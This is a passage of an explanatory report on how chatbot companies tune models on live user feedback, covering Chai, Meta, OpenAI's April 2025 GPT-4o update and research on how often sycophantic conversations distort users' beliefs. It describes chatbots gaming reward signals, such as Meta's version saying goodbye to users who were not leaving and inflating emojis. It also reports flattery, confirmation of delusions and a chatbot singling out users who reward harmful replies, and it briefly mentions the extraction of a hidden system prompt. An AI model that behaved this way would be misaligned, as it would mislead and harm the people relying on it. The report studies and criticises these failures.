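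Whether companies would adopt such rankings voluntarily depends largely on how much engagement they would lose. Chronological feeds reduced engagement substantially in the Meta experiment, but moving hostile posts may reduce it much less. In their 2024 paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. They conclude that any loss to the platform is probably small.

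However, a loss of engagement too small for these experiments to detect could still matter to a company. The experiment that reduced hostile posts had about 360 people in each group. By the usual rule for A/B tests, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X. If the standard deviation was also about 44 minutes, the experiment could have missed a loss of 9 minutes a day, or a fifth of the total. Adjusting for how much people used X beforehand makes the test more sensitive, but probably not the forty times more sensitive needed to detect a change of half a per cent, which Kuaishou reports as a significant gain.

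## Chatbots tuned on live user signals

Chatbot companies can test conversations on their users the way social media companies test feeds. A chatbot writes everything its users read, so tuning it on their reactions can change how it talks and how honest it is, as well as what it talks about. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have all tuned chatbots on user reactions in products with millions of users. Chai and Meta published their results, and OpenAI described its methods after an update went wrong.

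### Chai and longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these characters more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model that is very weak by current standards. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. The researchers then trained a small reward model on users' behaviour. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies and the reward model picked the one to send.

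Users supplied the training labels by using the app. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one. A third predicted whether both would happen. Irvine and colleagues gave a chatbot using each reward model to a separate group of new users for thirty days, and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

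| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that judged the three versions by conversation length alone would have chosen the worst one for retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so that version's lower retention is probably real, but the gap between the other two could be chance.

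Explicit ratings were less useful. Chai asked for a star rating on 5 per cent of replies, and 84 per cent of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. One trained to predict three stars or more lengthened conversations by about 10 per cent, apparently because it learned to avoid bad replies.

Irvine and colleagues also tested how the amount of user data affects engagement in a real product, training reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million examples. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added 5. With all 24 million examples, conversations were about 50 per cent longer than without a reward model, though about 14 points of this came from letting the reward model read more of each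 conversation. The gains had not levelled off, but each further 11 points would require ten times as many examples. A company's advantage from having more users therefore grows slowly, as the research on overoptimization would suggest.

These results need some caution because the manuscript is unfinished, with an "X" in place of some numbers. Irvine and colleagues also assume that people talk for longer and return because they find the replies captivating. This is reasonable for an entertainment app, but a lonely person may return every night to a conversation he wishes he could give up. The paper's measures all track use or approval, so they could not distinguish him from a satisfied user.

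### Hearts and farewells

Han and colleagues went further in Meta's experiment with heart emojis by training the chatbot itself on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to the versions with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which they called baseline, moderate and aggressive. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

The moderate version received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version received 28 per cent more. Hearts are rare, so these gains amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. Even with a million prompts per version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the moderate gain ran from about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person can send many. A product with a hundredth of the traffic could not have detected the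 moderate gain in the same time.

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and more likely to end the conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the baseline to 2.0 per cent in the moderate version and 2.8 per cent in the aggressive one. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user kept typing gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye.

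People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. The reward model picked up the association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

However, the farewells account for little of the increase in hearts. If replies containing "bye" still earned twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would increase hearts by only about 2 per cent. Most of the 28 per cent increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone. The change in tone is harder to judge, because some users may really have preferred it. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone matters most.

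The change in the chatbot's manner also affected every user, though the feedback behind it came from a small minority of conversations. For every 280 extra hearts, the aggressive version produced about 21,000 extra replies containing "bye".

Scores from Meta's helpfulness reward model fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one, and safety scores fell in both. Users rarely give hearts to a refusal, even when refusing is right, and the heart model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. The paper's introduction says that hearts rose by up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the 28 per cent rise came from the aggressive version, which lost the most helpfulness.

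Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A user whose first-day replies received hearts 10 percentage points more often had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. If 40 per cent of other users returned, about 42 per cent of these users would. But people who already like a product may both leave hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep anyone. The paper reports no effect of the tuned versions on retention, and it warns that premature farewells could reduce engagement in the long run. Gaming feedback can therefore make a chatbot worse at holding people's attention. Meta's chatbot tended to end conversations after being rewarded for hearts, whereas Chai got longer conversations by rewarding replies that kept them going.

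### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta's work on AI characters is a longer record of repeated tuning. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, seven of these eight increased engagement compared with the version in use at the time. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth of engagement and 19.4 per cent in depth, from different versions.

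Some of these gains came from new features. Letting users ask a character for a picture raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, and letting characters send pictures unprompted contributed to a further 2.1 per cent. Some improvements were probably good for users. Needless refusals in user conversations fell from over 20 per cent of replies to under 5 per cent, and preachy replies became less common. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, but engagement figures can't show whether this extra warmth helped users or was merely enjoyable.

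Fresh data helped, as it did at Kuaishou. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from older versions. The model trained on the newer prompts achieved 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. A product with heavy traffic can supply fresh prompts after every update.

Version 12 was the only public version that failed its test. Before releasing a version, the team had reward models choose between its replies and the old version's replies to the same prompts. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change, and successful versions usually scored between 50 and 65 per cent. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent of comparisons according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, but only 43.7 per cent according to one trained on conversations with Meta's own testers. In the live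 test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

Nie and colleagues diagnosed overoptimization. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's high scores were no longer reliable. One symptom was a large increase in emojis. The team then capped the win rate at 65 per cent, with 60 per cent as the ideal, and began to treat disagreement between the two reward models as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits and increased engagement again.

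The ceiling is based on one failure and a few successes, so the figure is only a rough guide. The ceiling also protects only against mistakes that make the product less engaging. Version 12 failed the live test because its faults put people off. A version whose faults kept people talking could have scored 60 per cent and passed.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of direct training

Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted user reactions directly in reinforcement learning. Besides the tendency to press thumbs up at the end of a chat, they found three other problems with such predictions:

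- **Delayed approval.** People seldom reward a clarifying question, though they may reward the answer it makes possible. A model that predicts thumbs up therefore favours a long answer over a useful question.
- **Different habits in different conversations.** Romantic role-play and requests for images attract different proportions of positive reactions. A reward model can predict reactions well by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
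- **Earlier mood.** If the user has been happy for the last ten messages, the model tends to give the next reply a high score, whatever it contains.

When the team compared whole versions, predictions of continued chats and thumbs up still agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so the predictions remained useful for choosing fine-tuning examples. Nie and colleagues also cite version 12 as a reason not to use them directly in reinforcement learning, though they don't say how much of that version's reward came from predicted user reactions.

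Han and colleagues, also at Meta, did train directly on such predictions and considered the moderate version a good balance. Both teams still found that a model of users' reactions becomes unreliable under strong optimization. Han's team responded by giving the signal a small weight, while the other team moved it to an earlier stage.

Some unwanted habits would remain even with a better reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations used as prompts. A company that trains on recent conversations can therefore reinforce its previous chatbot's habits, even when no user has rewarded them.

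### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest failure of this kind at a leading developer came from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later gave a fuller account in the *New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them unnamed.

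OpenAI had prepared several candidate versions of the update. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It generally scored well in OpenAI's internal evaluations. A candidate known internally as HH won the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI says some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was. OpenAI does not dispute that it released the update because trial users liked it.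 It had to weigh the testers' impressions against good metrics because its release process included no test for sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

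OpenAI restored a March update known as GG, which was less sycophantic than HH but still flattered users. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. They say OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in science, mathematics and coding.

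### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's tentative explanation is that each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to measure its effect.

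The model's hidden instructions may also have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the versions used before and after the rollback. By his account, the earlier version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI did not confirm his account, but if he was right, part of the problem did not come from user feedback.

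If GG was already sycophantic, the thumbs signal added in April can't be the whole explanation. A *Wall Street Journal* article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), suggests a longer history. It describes a later struggle to make ChatGPT more popular. Notes by ziyunli, which share the article's title and quote part of it, give its account of GPT-4o's training. OpenAI showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and trained the model on their choices. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily on these signals did not improve much on tests of science or reasoning, but engineers kept relying on the signals because the model was successful with users. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

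ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI could collect a lot of feedback while individual users hardly noticed. If each user compared one pair of replies every hundred days, OpenAI would collect 5 million comparisons a day, far more than it could plausibly buy from annotators.

The evidence for the main claims is uneven:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI |
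| Trial users liked it, and testers felt something was off | OpenAI |
| Trial users were more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
| Staff discussed sycophancy in a dedicated channel | Three unnamed employees |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o on millions of daily comparisons | Unnamed people, in the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Staff had warned against overusing user signals | The *Wall Street Journal*, without named sources |

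Training and selection probably both contributed to the model's flattery. The thumbs signal made agreeable replies more likely, and the A/B test then favoured a version that people liked and reportedly returned to. OpenAI used user feedback both to train the model and to check it, so a preference for flattery could affect both stages.

It is less clear what most users thought of HH. The trial users liked it, and the complaints came from what the *Times* called the company's "most vocal users", who may have been unusual. It is also possible that people enjoy individual flattering replies but dislike the chatbot once they notice the pattern, which fits OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback.

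OpenAI said it would put more weight on long-term user satisfaction, which should help if users tire of flattery after a few weeks. But a longer horizon also rewards changing users in ways that raise measured satisfaction later, including making them more dependent, so it would matter how OpenAI measured satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, and to act on testers' judgment even when A/B results looked good. The last promise most directly addresses the mistake it had just made.

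### From the rollback to GPT-5

The public noticed HH's flattery within two days, because anyone could see it and post an example. More private problems took longer to find. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the secrets of the universe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. OpenAI had a great many of these conversations because it had hundreds of millions of users, but the volume didn't help it find them until it started looking.

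In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 its default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and challenged delusional ideas more often. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A company can therefore make its chatbot less sycophantic even with a large user base.

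OpenAI later planned to withdraw GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but users protested, and within days it restored the older model for paying customers. Some users said the new model was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages told the *Times* that he described the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. With hundreds of millions of daily users, this meant at least 10 million more people.

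A usage target doesn't prove that OpenAI made the chatbot more flattering to meet it, since more people might also use a chatbot that became faster or gave better answers. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is often true, but HH had reportedly also brought people back, so the return rate alone doesn't show whether people came back for usefulness or flattery.

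In December, Altman followed with a "code red" calling for improvements to ChatGPT's personalization, speed, reliability and range. The pressure appears to have continued. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report, again from unnamed people, that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a problem.

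### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). Only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The *Times* had put daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger. The share is also a poor measure of GPT-4o's appeal, because free users could no longer choose the model after August.

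These users had a lot of influence for their number. OpenAI says their comments about GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. One important advantage of a setting over learned flattery is that users know they chose the friendly tone. But the setting doesn't guarantee that a friendly chatbot will still tell them the café would lose money.

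### Advertising and memory

OpenAI began showing ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in early February 2026, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). This changes how much a free user's time is worth to the company. Suppose an extra conversation costs 2 cents in computing. Without ads, the company loses 2 cents unless the conversation makes the person more likely to subscribe. If ads bring in 3 cents per conversation, the company makes 1 cent on each, so a hundred million extra conversations a day would earn it $1 million a day.

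Advertising therefore strengthens the commercial reason to prolong use, but it did not create the problem. OpenAI released HH more than nine months before the advertisements appeared, and the usage target also predates them. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* reported that Altman's December memo put advertising plans on hold so that staff could concentrate on improving the chatbot. Competition for users mattered more to the company then than advertising revenue. The most detailed accounts of how OpenAI trains and selects its models date from 2025, so they can't show whether advertising has since affected either process.

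Memory could also change the incentive. ChatGPT can draw on summaries of earlier conversations and stored facts about the user, and can use them to mirror that person's tone. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to use notes of this kind to single out the users who would reward harmful replies. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. OpenAI did not yet have routine tests for sycophancy at the time.

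Memory also makes a chatbot harder to leave. Someone who has told it about his work and family for a year would have to start again with a rival. This could reduce the pressure to please him, since he is less likely to switch over an unwelcome answer. It could equally make him more likely to stay after the service has stopped being good for him.

### How much companies disclose

Public sources only partly show how companies use feedback in late 2026. OpenAI still uses it in some form, since its *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant, released after GPT-4o was retired, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. This could mean that OpenAI trained the model on millions of ratings, or that its staff read complaints and wrote better guidelines. These two methods would create very different amounts of optimization pressure.

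Meta has published much more detail, including reward weights, a failed version and the results of live tests. But both of its papers describe models built on Llama 3, and the reported tests of its characters end in April 2025. Han and colleagues do not say whether Meta released either heart-tuned version after the experiment. Neither paper reports the most important outcome, whether users were better off.

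Evidence about these companies doesn't necessarily apply to others. Anthropic, for example, had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, but a company can do that whether or not it trains on its users' ratings. Google and xAI have the same commercial reasons to train on user feedback, but we can't infer from this that either company does.

Outsiders would need to know how much weight OpenAI gives to user signals in training, and whether a more accurate version can be released if it brings fewer people back. Neither OpenAI's post-mortem nor the *Times* report gives the increase in return visits during HH's A/B test. That figure would show roughly how much usage the company gave up when it withdrew the update.

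## What users reward and how often they are harmed

Training on user feedback does harm only if users sometimes reward replies that are bad for them, and the problem is serious only if this happens often or has severe effects. Companies seldom publish evidence on either point. Researchers have looked for evidence in records of real conversations, in surveys, and in experiments that compare agreeable chatbots with critical ones.

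### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could distort what a user believes, values or does. For example, Claude might confirm that a man's colleagues are spying on him, tell a woman that her partner is toxic and she must leave, or write every message someone sends to a date. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript whether the user came to believe something false or acted against their own values. Another Claude model rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe.

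To see how users judged these conversations, the researchers took more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Some contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying he regretted sending Claude's message. The table compares the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
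|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

People therefore tended to approve of these conversations at the time, and to disapprove once they had acted and seen the result. But this reversal comes partly from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify such cases. Someone who regretted a message but never told Claude would not be counted. People who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied. Asking for ratings some weeks later might reveal bad advice about a café, but it would be less likely to reveal a delusion.

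The high ratings don't prove that users preferred the distorting replies. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who already trusts Claude completely may be more likely both to hand over a decision and to press thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which rules out the explanation that people rate more generously when they talk about relationships than about code. Users also chose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic notes that they are more likely to rate ones that stand out as good or bad.

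However, the reason for the correlation may not matter much to a company that trains on ratings. A reward model trained on Claude's ratings could learn to give higher scores to moral verdicts and ready-made scripts, as Meta's heart model did with "bye", even if the correlation exists because users who ask for them tend to give higher ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's standard reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with the user inviting the assistant to overstep, for example by asking to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce a bad reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model picked the reply it scored highest from samples of increasing size. The share of picked replies that were distorting hardly changed as the samples grew.

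The reward model did not amplify the behaviour as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, which is partly reassuring. But it did not discourage the behaviour either, so more training against this reward model would not have removed it. The two results are also hard to compare directly, because the reward model chose between replies to the same invented message, whereas users rated different conversations about their own lives. The model that labelled the replies also sometimes treated nearly identical replies differently.

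### Agreeable and critical advice

Experiments can hold the situation constant and change only the reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the original poster in each case. Participants read either a reply that sided with the poster or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

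After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where the approving reply made people feel 62 per cent more in the right in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human.

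People also liked the approving chatbot better. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions, according to the preprint that Cheng and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title. The two groups described their chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. This is probably the most worrying detail, because people who think an opinion is impartial have little reason to seek another.

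However, the experiment had no neutral chatbot. Participants were about 0.6 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to return to the approving chatbot than to the disapproving one. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, it is unclear how much of that difference came from people rewarding flattery and how much from people punishing a chatbot that had called their behaviour unacceptable. The live experiment also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they apologised or returned, and nobody established who had been at fault in their conflicts.

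In a later experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. Lee (2026) summarizes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot scored about the same as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

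If this result is typical, a company with an ordinary chatbot would gain little approval by making it more agreeable, but would lose some by making it more critical. Pressure from users would then mainly preserve existing sycophancy. It could still increase sycophancy toward people whose tastes differ from the average, such as those who want a chatbot to confirm a delusion. Hall and Hart studied one conversation on one kind of subject, and did not measure whether people made better decisions after the chatbot challenged them. A person who learns over several months that a critical chatbot is usually right might come to prefer it.

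Cheng and colleagues' tests of 11 models also suggest that ordinary chatbots already lean towards approval. On average across three collections of messages, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. One collection consisted of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all of them cases where the forum had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these. This measure counts any disagreement with the forum as sycophancy, even when there were good reasons to disagree. Cheng and colleagues say the finding holds with other baselines.

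### How often conversations go wrong

To estimate how common these problems are, Sharma and colleagues used a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, rather than rated conversations. They counted a conversation as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over most moral judgments to it. The table shows their results alongside two estimates OpenAI published in October 2025.

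| What the researchers counted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 Claude conversations |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 Claude conversations |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had been distorted | 1 in 2,100 Claude conversations |
| Signs that a user's actions had been distorted | 1 in 5,600 Claude conversations |
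| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 1 in 1,400 weekly ChatGPT users (0.07%) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 1 in 670 weekly ChatGPT users (0.15%) |

Although each rate is low, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if it behaved like Claude and had similar users. Usually, a user proposed a belief, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user built on the confirmation. Most of these conversations did not involve invented facts, and many became more extreme as they went on.

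The risk also varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, against less than 1 per cent of those about software. Because software made up around 40 per cent of use, the average for all conversations is a poor estimate of the risk to someone who consults a chatbot mainly about their marriage.

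Because severe cases are so rare, classification errors can greatly affect their measured rate. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but a moderate conversation rated as severe would also fall within that margin. For distorted beliefs, Anthropic's figures imply about 4,000 moderate conversations per million and 770 severe ones. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, they would make up about half of the 770. An initial filter also caused errors in the other direction, discarding about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

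The rates are also per conversation, whereas the expected harm depends on how many people are affected. Suppose each user has 500 conversations a year. If conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were spread randomly across users, about 32 per cent of users would have at least one. If they occurred only among people who each had 50 of them, fewer than 1 per cent of users would be affected, but much more seriously. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the severe conversations often involved people who returned to Claude repeatedly for guidance. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not count how many people were affected.

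A human comparison is also missing. Friends take sides and give bad advice, and a person who seriously misled someone in fewer than ten of 10,000 conversations might be a better confidant than most. But a friend's errors affect only a few people and vary between friends, while a widely used chatbot can repeat the same error with anyone who asks in a similar way.

### Distress, attachment and well-being

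OpenAI's estimates count people instead of conversations, but they describe users' condition without measuring how the chatbot affected it. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. At that number, the rates in the table imply that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million show heightened attachment. Some of these people would have been ill or lonely without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because of their difficulties. To tell whether ChatGPT made them better or worse, OpenAI would have to compare them with similar people who did not use it, or who used a version that responded differently.

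Estimates of attachment also depend heavily on what researchers count as attachment. The Indian Express' *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend* reports a 2026 survey by Elon University and the *Washington Post* in which 27 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions. Nearly a third of these people, or about 9 per cent of all adults, regarded their main chatbot as a friend. That is some sixty times OpenAI's rate for heightened attachment, but calling a chatbot a friend is a much weaker sign of trouble and may not be one at all.

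Some people also act on what a chatbot tells them. Lee describes a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and about 80 of those (17.8 per cent) said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. That is about 8 per cent of everyone surveyed. The survey does not show whether the advice was bad or whether they would have decided differently without it. But it suggests that people commonly use chatbots for important decisions, so even a modest bias towards agreement could affect many of those decisions.

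A randomized trial can separate a chatbot's effects from users' existing problems. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

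The engaging voice produced no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence and problematic use. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. People who used ChatGPT longer each day had worse outcomes on average, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness could have caused heavy use as easily as heavy use caused loneliness.

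The trial tested voices and topics, not sycophancy. Because every participant used ChatGPT, it could not measure the effect of using ChatGPT compared with not using it. It was also far too small to study the rarest harms. At OpenAI's weekly rate for possible psychosis or mania, a group of 1,000 would include fewer than one affected person on average. In a parallel analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, OpenAI found that emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group, and warned that averages across the platform could hide effects on that group.

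### Changes over time

Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common among the rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This is what we would expect if harm per user increases as a product grows. The increase also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it.

But this is weak evidence that growth made Claude more harmful. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or vulnerable people may have become more likely to leave ratings. People may also have sent fewer complaints about ordinary mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would raise the share of other feedback. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened gradually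 over several months.

A longer record comes from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened a day after ChatGPT's launch. Researchers who tracked its posts found that discussion of using ChatGPT for mental health support and of becoming emotionally attached to it rose steadily, starting almost immediately after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. Their method could have detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. The rise began nearly a year before the flattering update of April 2025, so that update can't have started it.

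People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and the researchers knew from later events what to look for. Posts can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Still, a product with hundreds of millions of users generates a lot of public evidence, so outsiders can sometimes notice a change before the company admits to it.

### Memory and long conversations

Users' approval isn't the only thing that can make a chatbot more agreeable. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested the effect of memory on five leading models. They wrote artificial conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science or medicine, or a rule that would justify acting immorally. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the full earlier conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. Their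 measure was

sycophancy = correct answers that switch to the user's wrong answer / all answers that were correct without any earlier conversation

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

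This probably happened because the notes recorded the user's opinion without the chatbot's reply. In the café example, a memory system might record that the man believes his café will be profitable, but not that the chatbot told him the rent exceeds the revenue. Months later, the chatbot would have a record of his belief and no reason to doubt it. When the simulated user accepted the correction, sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent. Accurate notes could also lead models to replace a wrong answer with the right one.

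Bensal and colleagues work for Writer, a company that sells AI systems, and they did not test the memory built into ChatGPT. The moral questions may also exaggerate the problem, because a model could interpret a note about the user's principles as a guide to how he wants his questions answered. But the experiment shows that adding a memory system can make an otherwise accurate model defer to the user without further training.

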